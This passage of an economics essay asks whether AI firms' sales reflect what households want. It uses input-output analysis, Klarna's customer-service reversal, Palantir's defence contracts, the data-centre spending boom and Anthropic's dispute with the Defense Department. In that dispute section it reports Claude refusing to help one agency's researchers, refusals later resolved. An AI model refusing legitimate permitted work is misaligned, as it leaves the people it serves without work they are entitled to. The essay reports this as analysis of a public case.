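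Another of the firms is a trucking company. Hauliers work mostly for other businesses, but the goods they carry go to different kinds of final buyer. A truck may carry shoes to a shop one day, where households will buy them, and servers to a new data centre the next. Suppose that 70% of the company's loads end up with households, 20% with firms that are investing and 10% with the government. If the company uses Claude to plan its routes, it makes sense to divide its spending on Claude in the same proportions. Anthropic cannot see this split, because it sends one bill for all the routes.

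### Tracing sales to final buyers

Economists make this division for whole economies with input-output analysis, which Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. They start with a table, A, of how much of each input an industry uses up to make one unit of its product, and a list, f, of everything final buyers purchase. They then solve for x, the total output of each industry.

Each industry has to produce enough for final buyers and enough for the other industries that use its product. In symbols, x = Ax + f. Solving for x gives

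x = (I − A)⁻¹f

where I is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number one. The version with a single industry is easier to picture. If a bakery uses up a tenth of its bread as crumbs in the next batch, it must bake 1/(1 − 0.1), or about 1.11, loaves for every loaf it sells. The formula does the same for hundreds of industries at once. It adds up what final buyers purchase, the inputs to those purchases, the inputs to those inputs, and so on. The rounds shrink, because each industry spends only part of the value of its product on inputs, so the sum comes to a finite total.

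In a hypothetical economy, makers of consumer goods use 0.10 units of AI services for each unit they produce, and makers of computing equipment use 0.20. Households buy 700 units of consumer goods and 10 units of AI services directly. Investing firms buy 200 units of computing equipment, and the government buys 20 units of AI services. The table below shows how much AI each purchase requires, before and after households cut back and investing firms spend more.

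| Final purchase | Amount at first | AI needed | Amount later | AI needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer goods (households) | 700 | 70 | 500 | 50 |
| AI services (households) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Computing equipment (investing firms) | 200 | 40 | 600 | 120 |
| AI services (government) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total AI output | | 140 | | 200 |

An industry can sell mostly to businesses and still depend mostly on households. At first the AI industry sells 110 of its 140 units, or 79%, to other firms, a share close to the estimate for Anthropic. Yet 80 units, or 57%, trace to households, because most of the firms that buy AI make things for them.

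Then households cut their purchases of consumer goods from 700 to 500, while investors raise their purchases of equipment from 200 to 600. AI output grows from 140 to 200, but the part that traces to household purchases falls from 80 to 60. The AI industry's customers are still mainly firms, so a manager looking only at the split between business and private customers would hardly notice the change. To see it, she would have to ask what the business customers make and who buys it.

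An intermediate sale does not by itself undermine the consumer sovereignty argument. Premise 2, that every chain ends with a final buyer, holds here by construction because the formula assigns every unit of output to some final purchase. The argument depends on who that buyer is and, if it is an investing firm, on whether the equipment will later make things that households want.

The method treats the numbers in A as fixed, which is reasonable for the flour in bread but not for a firm's use of Claude. Customers who were already buying from Anthropic a year earlier now spend about nine times as much, according to the retention rate in The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). Few of them can be selling nine times as many goods, so they must be using far more AI for each unit they sell.

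Suppose the makers of consumer goods in the example double their use of AI to 0.20 per unit while households still buy only 500 units. The AI that traces to households rises to 110, more than the original 80, although households have fewer goods than before. The extra AI may have improved the goods, replaced staff, or been wasted. Tracing shows whose spending supports the AI industry, but other evidence is needed to find out what that spending bought.

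Nobody can yet run the calculation for Anthropic with real numbers. The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes input-output tables for the United States, but they have no separate row for AI services. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists the company under industry code 7372, packaged software, which also covers accounting programs and video games.

Code is the hardest case to classify. When a firm writes software for its own use and expects to keep it for more than a year, American statisticians record it as investment, like the bakery's oven. Much of what Claude produces is code of this kind. Under30CEO reports that the interviewees described 100 internal tools they had built with AI. Eighty automated tasks people used to do by hand, and twenty replaced software from a vendor. If the statisticians treat such tools like other in-house software, a good part of Anthropic's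 sales to firms serves investment, even when the firm sells groceries. The household share may therefore be smaller than a list of customers suggests.

### How the signal weakens

A household's money can reach Anthropic without any information about what the household wanted. A patient chooses a dentist for the location, the price and the quality of the fillings. The AI agent that answers the phone is a small part of what she pays for, like the ten-cent forecast in the four-dollar loaf. If she dislikes the agent but likes the dentist, she will probably stay, and neither the office nor Anthropic will learn much from her decision.

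The office chooses the AI, and it has its own reasons. It will care about patients' convenience as far as this affects bookings, and about the cost of the alternative, a night-shift receptionist. For many firms, cost seems to matter a lot. Two thirds of the companies in Anthropic's interviews were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI, and nine had cut contractors, including customer-service staff, according to Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026). One interviewee said the firm was buying tokens instead of hiring.

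Firms apply the same test to Anthropic's prices. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes companies that object to the size of their AI bills and quotes a chief executive who sees a growing risk that businesses will switch to cheaper models. Anthropic warned investors that customers might do so. This is market discipline, and it supports premise 1. But it gives Anthropic a reason to make each task cheaper, which helps households only if the cheaper task is still done well or the saving reaches them in lower prices.

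Some evidence points against this gloomy view. Most of the benefits the 58 firms described came from doing more or better work, and the dental office added a new service. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company that gave them an AI assistant. The agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and customers became politer and asked for a manager less often. The company saved money, and its customers appear to have gained too. In that case, though, a person read the AI's suggestion and decided whether to send it.

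An example from Anthropic's interviews shows how a company can mistake careful work for wasted time. Inc. Russia reports that managers at one firm expected AI to let them hire 90% fewer people to process applications than they had planned. The existing staff still spent more than ten minutes checking some applications, although the managers thought two minutes would now be enough. The staff may have been protecting their jobs, but they may also have been catching errors that would have seriously harmed an applicant. An applicant would probably prefer the longer check, but that preference reaches Anthropic only if the firm shares it.

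Staff seem to slow down bad uses of AI more often than customers do. Interviewees mentioned employee resistance 43 times and client scepticism 13 times. Counting mentions is a crude measure, and the interviewees were managers and employees, who hear more from colleagues than from clients. Still, a firm whose customers rarely complain has little reason to change what it does for their sake.

### Klarna's return to human staff

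Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay for purchases later or in instalments, went through the whole cycle in public. It used OpenAI's models, so the case concerns business customers of AI in general, not Anthropic's in particular. In February 2024 it announced, in *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month*, that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. The company said the assistant solved shoppers' problems in under two minutes, down from eleven, and left them as satisfied as human agents had. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

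By May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, took a different view. He told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost when organising its customer service and that quality had suffered (*Klarna Turns From AI to Real Person Customer Service*, 2025). Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person.

Klarna published no figures on how far quality had fallen, and its earlier claim about satisfaction may have been accurate as an average. Most people who contact a payments company have a simple question, such as when a refund will arrive, which an assistant can answer in seconds. A shopper who is being charged for a coat that never came has a harder problem. If there are a hundred refund questions for every missing coat, average satisfaction can stay high even if the shoppers with missing coats don't get their problems solved.

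The correction was also modest. Klarna began with a trial of two remote workers and kept the assistant for most conversations. In November 2025 it told investors that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than at the start. Klarna had added people for the cases the AI handled badly, which is roughly what customers would want if they valued speed on easy questions and human help with hard ones.

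Competition probably explains much of this. A shopper chooses how to pay each time she buys something online, and the buttons for a card or for PayPal are usually next to Klarna's. Shops pay Klarna a fee when she picks it, so Klarna loses money if a dissatisfied shopper picks another option for her next purchase. But Klarna was also preparing to sell shares in New York, which it did in September 2025, and investors would not have welcomed a reputation for poor service. Nothing Klarna has published shows how much each motive mattered. Even where shoppers can switch this easily, the company took more than a year to say publicly that it had gone wrong.

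### Where no correction would come

Customers often cannot leave a firm as easily as Klarna's shoppers can. A mortgage lender may pass the handling of a borrower's payments to a company she has never heard of, which she can leave only by refinancing. A policyholder learns how her insurer treats claims when she files one after a fire, and by then no other insurer will cover the damage. Even at Klarna, a shopper who disputes a debt cannot move it to another lender and can only avoid using Klarna again.

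The pressure can be weak. In a hypothetical example, a company receives a million calls a year and saves $3 on each by using AI, or $3 million in all. The service gets worse for 100,000 callers, who each lose $40 worth of time and trouble. Their total loss is $4 million, more than the company saves. If a customer brings in $50 of profit a year, the company comes out behind that year only if more than 60,000 of those callers leave. That many could conceivably leave if switching takes one click, but if it takes a month of paperwork, almost everyone will stay and the company will keep using AI.

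Managers who look further ahead will be more careful. A customer who would otherwise have stayed for ten years is worth about $500, so losing 6,000 of them would wipe out the saving. Firms that depend on long relationships therefore have a stronger reason to keep service good, as long as their managers expect to still be there when the customers leave.

A defender of consumer sovereignty could reply that many people like cheap service. Travellers complain about budget airlines but still fill them, and few would pay double for better service. If competition forces the company to pass on its $3 million in lower prices, customers who rarely call may be happy with the bargain. This reply is good when buyers know what they are giving up. But buyers can't see the quality of a claims department on the day of purchase as they can the price, so competition tends to be stronger on price than on what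 happens after something goes wrong.

Weak competition removes the pressure. A household with only one electricity supplier cannot switch to another if the supplier's AI agent misreads meters. The same can happen in a market with many firms if they all adopt similar systems at about the same time, because a customer who leaves one firm over its bad phone service will find the same problem at the next. Klarna's shoppers had a better option only because other ways to pay already existed.

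Some of the people affected by Claude are not customers of Anthropic or of the firms it sells to. When an employer uses Claude to sort job applications, the employer is the customer, and it will be satisfied if the people it hires are good. A qualified applicant whom the system wrongly rejects has no purchase to withhold in response. If enough good candidates are available, the employer may never find out about the mistake.

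Anthropic does have a legal duty to consider such people, whether or not they buy anything. It is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose besides profit. According to its registration statement, it must therefore balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people "materially affected" by its conduct. But under Delaware law only stockholders can sue to enforce this duty, so the rejected applicant would have to rely on one of them to do so.

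## Palantir and defence contracts: government as the buyer

When an army buys targeting software, it is the final buyer, and it pays with money from taxes and government borrowing. Palantir, an American company whose software combines an organisation's data and helps staff act on it, gets about half of its revenue from governments. Premise 3, that final buyers are mainly households, does not hold for that half of its revenue.

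### Who pays Palantir

Palantir (2026) reported revenue of $2.313 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Commercial customers paid $1.168 billion, according to 金融界's *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That leaves about $1.145 billion, or 49.5%, from governments. In the United States, businesses paid $984 million and the government $953 million. It was the first quarter in which American businesses paid more than the government. A year earlier they had paid $397 million and the government $486 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *Palantir U.S. commercial revenue passes government sales* (2026).

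Palantir's worldwide sales to governments rose by about 81% in a year, from the $633 million given in Webull's *Palantir (PLTR) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, but its sales to businesses grew even faster.

These figures classify sales by who signed the contract, who may not be the final buyer. If a shipyard buys Palantir's software to build submarines, the sale counts as commercial, but the navy is the final buyer. Some of the commercial half may therefore also depend on public money.

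Premise 1, that firms live on sales, describes Palantir better than it does OpenAI or Anthropic. Palantir made an operating profit of $1.085 billion in the quarter, 47% of its revenue, so it doesn't need investors to cover its costs. But the American government accounts for 41% of its sales, so relying on sales means Palantir has to follow closely what that one buyer wants.

### What the Pentagon has ordered

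In July 2025 the Defense Department chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to develop AI tools for national-security work (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025). Each contract had a ceiling of $200 million. Two much larger agreements followed, with Palantir and with Anduril, which makes drones, weapons and the software that runs them. The table lists these agreements and two recent orders. Figures in all but the first row come from Observer's *Alex Karp, Palmer Luckey and the Pentagon's New Defense-Tech Order* (2026).

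| Date | Supplier | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Up to $200 million each | AI tools for national-security missions |
| July 2025 | Palantir | Up to $10 billion over ten years | Software for the Army and other defence agencies |
| March 2026 | Anduril | Up to $20 billion over ten years | A single contract replacing more than 120 separate purchases |
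| August 2026 | Palantir and Anduril | $192 million | First eight production units of TITAN, a system that helps soldiers find targets |
| September 2026 | Palantir | $48.1 million | Software to manage ammunition, replacing nine older systems |

The ceilings make the spending look larger than it is. The Army calls Palantir's $10 billion a maximum and has not committed to spending it. Anduril's president said his company's agreement had "no money attached to it". Palantir's part of the two orders in the table came to about $175 million, less than 2% of its ceiling.

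Government budgets also affect when the Pentagon buys. A household can keep money it doesn't spend, but an agency often loses what it hasn't committed by the end of the financial year. The economists Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney studied American federal contracts from 2004 to 2009. According to Observer, they found that agencies spent 4.9 times as much in the last week of the year as in an average week, and that the computing projects ordered that week received lower quality ratings. A supplier can therefore win a sale because an appropriation is about to expire, and such a sale is weak evidence even of what the agency needs.

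### Anthropic's terms of use

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, shows what a government buyer may ask for. Anthropic was already supplying Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Its contracts excluded mass surveillance of people in the United States and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the Department had demanded that the company allow "any lawful use" and that he had refused.

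According to DW, the Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in either of the excluded uses: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or weapons that operate without human involvement. But he objected to a supplier deciding the matter, saying in a statement quoted by Common Dreams that "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms" of operational decisions.

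In March 2026 the Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. This went further than cancelling a contract, because the Department could now also tell its other contractors to stop using Claude in their work for it. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. It relied on Claude's refusal to help researchers at one agency and on Anthropic's objection that a possible military operation would break its terms (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*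 (2026) that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The Department planned to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

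Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the military asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates". Many private users would like the same, since they also complain when a chatbot refuses a harmless request. The two kinds of buyer differ in who is harmed when the system answers a request it should have refused. A private user who asks for a recipe and gets a bad one is the person who eats it, whereas an agency that uses AI to assemble records of people's movements gets its answers while the people in the records lose their privacy.

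The Department's argument is stronger than it may look. Voters choose the government and nobody votes for Anthropic's board, so a company that overrides a lawful order takes a decision away from the public's representatives. Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but he replied that the law on surveillance had fallen behind the technology. American agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements and browsing without a warrant, and AI can now assemble those records into a picture of anyone's life. Allowing "any lawful use" would therefore permit a kind of surveillance that voters have never been asked about.

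Anthropic could afford to refuse because its contract was worth at most $200 million, about 1% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Refusing would have been much harder for a company that got 41% of its revenue from the American government.

### Voters in place of customers

Households pay for defence software through their taxes, but they have no say over the purchase as customers. If the Army spent the full $10 billion of its Palantir contract evenly over ten years, the cost would be about $6 a year for each of the roughly 160 million income-tax returns that Americans file. A taxpayer who dislikes the contract can't deduct that $6 from her taxes the way she could cancel a $20 ChatGPT subscription. She can influence the purchase by voting for the people who set the budget and oversee the agencies.

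That influence is less precise than a purchase. A voter chooses between a few candidates every few years, and each candidate stands for hundreds of policies. She may support a party for its position on schools and get its position on surveillance as well. She also needs to know what the government is buying. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), Biddle described military contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that his news organisation, The Intercept, had to sue to obtain.

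A large advantage of voting over spending is that every voter gets the same number of votes, although donations and lobbying give richer people other ways to be heard. A rejected job applicant who has nothing to buy can still vote, but people abroad whom the weapons may hit cannot.

Voting may be a better way than buying to find out what people want from defence. An army that protects a city protects everyone in it, including those who refuse to pay. If defence depended on voluntary subscriptions, many people who wanted it would leave the cost to their neighbours, and the army would be smaller than people wanted. Taxes solve this problem. A citizen who fears invasion may well think TITAN is worth more than anything she could have bought with her share of the price. But public purchasing can go badly wrong when voters don't control it, as it did when Soviet planners put arms and heavy industry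 ahead of household goods.

### A contract for hospitals

Much of what governments buy goes to households more directly. In November 2023 NHS England, which ran the English health service, gave a group led by Palantir a software contract worth up to £330 million over seven years. The software brings together hospitals' information on waiting lists, operating theatres and free beds, so a scheduler can see that a theatre is empty on Thursday and find a patient who is ready for a hip operation.

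The patient never chose Palantir and doesn't pay the bill, but she wants the operation. National accountants allow for this with a broader measure than household spending, called actual individual consumption, which also includes the health care and schooling that governments provide to individuals. They leave out defence because nobody can say which household consumed it. On the broader measure, part of government purchasing counts as household consumption, so premise 3 fails by less than Palantir's revenue split suggests.

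NHS England said that one trial site, North Tees and Hartlepool, had cut the number of patients staying three weeks or longer by more than a third. The comparison was with the hospitals' own past, so other changes there may explain part of the improvement. NHS England first published the contract with most of its pages blacked out. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, worried that patients would not trust Palantir with their records. Patients who distrust the company can't easily switch to another health service.

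Anthropic also does civilian work of this kind. Its founders wrote in their letter to investors that governments already use its AI in child services and social security administration, as well as in intelligence collection, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026). Social security benefits also give households money to spend as ordinary customers.

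But an agency that pays benefits may judge software differently from the people who claim them. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in the mid-2010s and involved no advanced AI, used averaged income figures to demand repayments from people on benefits. It affected more than 400,000 people, and many of the debts did not exist. In the budget, the scheme looked like a success because it promised to bring in money. Voters could have punished the government for Robodebt at the May 2019 election, but the government won. A Federal Court case, which the government later conceded, led it to abandon the method that November.

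### A state that no longer needs wages

Voters can take the place of customers only if governments keep responding to voters. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments will do so if AI takes over most paid work. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), whose title refers to the "resource curse" that some political scientists see in oil-rich countries.

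The argument starts from how states raise money. A government that taxes wages needs people to work, declare their earnings and put up with the tax. It gains from schools and hospitals because educated, healthy workers earn more and pay more tax. It also has reason to bargain with taxpayers, since people who feel cheated can hide income, strike or leave. In the United States, income and payroll taxes on individuals made up about 84% of federal revenue in the 2024 financial year, though the income tax also covers dividends and other property income.

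If profits from AI replaced wages, the government could collect most of its revenue from a few companies. In an invented economy with an income of 100, wages are 60 and profits are 40. The government taxes both at 25%, so it collects 15 from wages and 10 from profits. A general strike that halves wages costs it 7.5 of that 25, even if profits stay the same. If wages fall to 10 and profits rise to 90, the government still collects 25, but 22.5 of it comes from profits, and the same strike costs it only 1.25. Most citizens have then lost a way to put pressure on the government, although they can still vote.

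One objection is that many people already pay little tax on wages and still have political influence. Retired Americans, for example, live mostly on pensions and savings, but few politicians dare to cut their benefits because retirees vote in large numbers. Politicians in a working democracy need votes whether or not the voters pay tax. The argument therefore has to show that a government with independent money could weaken elections or would gradually stop fearing them.

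### Evidence from oil states

Oil gives governments money that depends on the work of relatively few citizens, so oil-rich countries offer a partial test. In the best-known study, *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared democracy scores in 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 with each country's oil exports as a share of its economy five years earlier. After allowing for income, religion, previous democracy scores and other factors, he found that countries that relied more on oil were less democratic, and that this was not confined to the Middle East.

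Ross proposed several explanations and found some support for each. Oil money lets rulers keep taxes low and buy support, which he called the rentier effect, and it pays for police and soldiers. It can also enrich a country without moving people into the skilled and urban jobs that have often accompanied demands for a say in government. The rentier effect is closest to the fear about AI profits.

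Most of Ross's evidence came from comparing different countries, and Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides its oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo instead followed countries over time, in some cases back to 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as its income from oil and minerals grew. They also compared the changes with those in neighbouring countries that had few resources. They found no general tendency towards dictatorship, and some of their results suggested a slight tendency towards democracy. Perhaps weak or autocratic states had come to depend on oil because little else in their economies grew.

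Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long time span hid a turning point. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then took over their oil industries and began to collect most of the profit. When Andersen and Ross analysed Haber and Menaldo's data separately for the years after about 1980, they found that oil did make a move from dictatorship to democracy less likely. If they are right, oil's effect depends on whether the state gets the money. In the AI argument the state does get it, through taxes, so the later period is the better comparison.

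Even then, the finding is more about dictatorships surviving than democracies failing. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is. The largest AI companies are mostly in the United States, where elections and courts are also much older than the new source of revenue. On this evidence, a sudden collapse of accountability there seems unlikely. A slower weakening is harder to rule out, because AI profits would replace wages as well as add to public revenue, whereas Norway's oil did not replace wages. Unlike an oil field, AI companies can also move to another country, and a government that feared losing them might pay more attention to a few companies than to its voters or its own plans.

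The comparison with oil states may also understate the danger, because those states still needed people to run them. In Iran, oil revenue had paid for one of the strongest armies in the region. In late 1978 striking oil workers cut off much of that revenue, and in February 1979 the army's commanders declared themselves neutral, which ended the monarchy. A government with automated industry and the fully autonomous weapons that Anthropic refused to supply would have less to fear from either group.

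## The data-centre build-out of 2025 and 2026

In the national accounts, a company that builds a data centre is a final buyer, just as an army is when it orders targeting software. The company hopes to sell what the data centre produces, but it can build the centre before anyone has agreed to buy. The American companies Alphabet (which owns Google), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are doing this on a very large scale. While the building lasts, a large part of the growth in American spending comes from investment by firms, and households matter to those firms mainly as customers they expect to have later.

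### What the four companies spend

In January 2026 the four companies planned at least $640 billion of capital spending (investment in buildings and equipment) for the year. The plans had reached about $725 billion after first-quarter results, according to the Financial Times. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put them at $720 billion to $745 billion in July and $720 billion to $740 billion in October. Microsoft had cut its plan by $5 billion, citing late deliveries by outside suppliers.

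The companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. At the planned rate, a full year of their spending equals about an eighth of all private investment in the United States, although some of the money goes to data centres abroad and some to other things, such as Amazon's warehouses.

Until recently the companies could pay for this spending from their operating cash and have plenty left over. In the first nine months of 2025 their operations brought in $144.3 billion more than they spent on property and equipment. In the same months of 2026 they brought in $498 billion and spent $496.7 billion, leaving $1.3 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. Fitzgerald counts over $515 billion of spending, probably because he includes equipment the companies lease. Alphabet and Meta spent over $66 billion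 buying back their own shares in the first nine months of 2025 but bought none in 2026.

Most of that $498 billion comes from advertising, online shopping, business software and rented computing. Households have therefore already paid for a good part of the build-out without choosing to. Someone who buys a sofa on Amazon helps to fund a data centre, but Amazon can't tell from the purchase whether she wants AI.

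### Investment and household consumption in GDP growth

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, revised up from a first estimate of 3.4%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The table shows how much each part of final demand contributed. Its figures come from Freedom Bunker's *Q3 GDP Revised Sharply Higher To 4.3%* (2026), an article on a partisan site, but they add up to the official total.

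| Part of final demand | Contribution to growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Household consumption | 2.78 |
| Fixed investment (buildings, equipment, software, housing) | 2.10 |
| Change in inventories | 1.64 |
| Government purchases | 0.97 |
| Net exports | −3.21 |

A component's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its growth rate. Consumption makes up about 68% of GDP and grew at 4.2%, so it contributed about 2.8 percentage points. Fixed investment is less than a fifth of GDP but grew at 12%, so it contributed three quarters as much as consumption. The contribution from inventories, the goods that firms hold in stock, often reverses in the next quarter.

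Households were still the largest source of growth, but almost all the investment growth seems to have come from AI. In the first estimate, spending on information processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% and spending on software at 9.6%, while housing investment fell by 3.3%, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*.

The official accounts have no line for AI, so economists have to estimate its contribution from other categories. The narrowest choice is computers and related equipment, which added 0.48 percentage points to real GDP growth in the first quarter of 2025, 0.38 in the second and 0.34 in the third, according to *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product*, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes on FRED from the official accounts. That leaves out software, data-centre buildings and power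 supply. James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, calculated that all information processing equipment, software and data centres accounted for 50.2% of GDP growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026, but much of that software has nothing to do with AI.

### Imported chips

The largest disagreements come from the treatment of imports. Goldman Sachs' chief economist said AI investment added "basically zero" to American growth in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI boosted US economy by basically zero in 2025*. He and Knightley can both be right, because Knightley's measure doesn't subtract imported equipment.

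GDP counts only what a country produces itself. Hannah Rubinton of the St. Louis Fed gave ColoradoBiz the example of a shop that buys a sofa from China for $500 and sells it for $1,000. GDP records mostly the $500 difference. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million, with $60 million spent on chips from Taiwan and $40 million on American builders, electricians and cooling equipment. Investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $60 million, and GDP rises by $40 million. The imported chips haven't reduced American output, although headlines about imports "dragging down" growth can suggest otherwise. Statisticians subtract the chips only because they have already counted them under investment.

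Economists at the Federal Reserve Board have estimated AI investment's contribution to GDP growth before and after subtracting imports. For what appears to be the last quarter of 2025, they put it at about 0.75 percentage points before and 0.14 after, according to Harici's *AI boom creates analytical challenge for central banks*. For the first quarter of 2026, they put it at 0.73 points after subtracting imports, about a third of that quarter's growth, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Imported computers and parts reduced the contribution by 0.45 points, so it was about 1.2 points before the subtraction. In the third quarter, imports of computers and chips roughly cancelled out investment in computers and software, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026).

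The smaller figure is the better measure of how much income the build-out creates in the United States. The larger one better shows whose orders direct production, since a factory in Taiwan that fills an order for data-centre chips is not making chips for phones. It is also the fair figure to compare with household consumption, because the 2.78 points for consumption include imported goods such as phones and sofas. On this basis the build-out is a large source of demand, but still well behind households. In most quarters it seems to have contributed between half a point and a little over one point.

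The two also overlap. Rising share prices have made richer households feel able to spend more, and Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* cites an estimate by Bigot and Espic (2026) that wealth gains explain about half of consumption growth in 2025. Much of those gains came from AI companies, so if the build-out stopped, some of the household spending in the table would probably stop too.

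### Investment as a bet on later sales

A defender of consumer sovereignty can answer that a data centre, like the bakery's oven, is an investment in meeting later household demand. The company that builds it expects to sell computing to firms like Anthropic. Those firms expect to sell AI to businesses like the dental office, which expect to have patients. On this view, households still decide whether the data centre is profitable, but only a few years after it is built.

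This reply holds only if three things are true. The builders' forecasts must be roughly right, or the resources will go into something nobody wants. The people who lose money on a bad forecast must be able to stop the spending. And the expected customers must be households or firms that serve them, because if a data centre earns its money from companies building more data centres, it is still unclear whether the investment will eventually serve households.

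Suppose a company spends $730 billion in one year on data centres that last six years on average, and wants a return of 10% a year. To recover that one year's spending, it needs about $168 billion a year for six years, after paying for electricity and staff. J.P. Morgan estimated in November 2025 that the industry would need over $600 billion of AI revenue a year to earn 10% on its infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware. The companies have raised their spending plans since then.

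OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent AI developers, had combined revenue of about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about an eighth of what the four companies spent on buildings and equipment that quarter. At that rate, their annual revenue would be $108 billion, less than a fifth of J.P. Morgan's figure.

That comparison is too harsh in two ways. It leaves out what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft earn from AI. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew by 48%, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, and AI was probably a large part of the reason. Adding cloud revenue would double-count some money, though, because Anthropic pays its cloud bills out of what its customers pay. The comparison also sets equipment that will last for years against a single quarter of fast-growing sales.

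How fast sales grow matters most here. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose by 47% between the second and third quarters. At that rate, the two companies would reach $600 billion a year in about fourteen months. At 10% a quarter, they would need four and a half years, by which time many of the chips installed in 2026 would be worn out or obsolete. The companies have to order the chips now, before anyone knows which growth rate is closer to what will happen.

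The builders and their customers expect to spend more than they take in for some time. In September 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI expected to use up about $115 billion of cash by the end of 2029. That forecast is old, and OpenAI has since grown faster than many people expected, but its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 alone was $10.9 billion. LaC News24 reports a Bank of America estimate that capital spending by the owners of the largest data centres could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, leaving them about $163 billion short of cash. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

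### Running on investors' money

Premise 1, that firms depend on sales, is weakest for OpenAI. In the third quarter, for every dollar it received from customers, the company needed another $1.09 from investors or from money it had already raised. If spending is a vote, customers had a little under half the votes on what OpenAI did that quarter. But part of its costs may be share-based pay, which uses no cash, and part is research on future models, which may benefit customers later.

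Investors' money can keep a company going without enough sales for a long time. Uber, founded in 2009, did not report an annual operating profit until 2023. For much of that period it sold rides for less than they cost to provide, and passengers bought more of them than they would have at full price. Investors' money therefore also makes sales a poorer guide to what people want. If a subscription costs $30 a month to provide and sells for $20, its popularity shows that people value it at $20 or more, but not that they value it at $30.

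Anthropic is much closer to covering its costs from sales. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026. The company's widely reported net loss of $80.7 billion came mostly from an accounting rule. Anthropic had borrowed money on terms that let the lenders take shares instead of repayment. As the shares became more valuable, it had to record the increase as a loss, though no cash left the company. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in that half-year and still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

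That money gives Anthropic a great deal of freedom from its customers, whether or not it uses that freedom. The company has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic also expected to raise about $84.6 billion after fees by selling shares in November, and the final share price was higher than the one used in that estimate. Together with the $131 billion, this would cover computing bills of $70.7 billion a year for about three years even if Anthropic lost every customer, provided it paid for nothing else.

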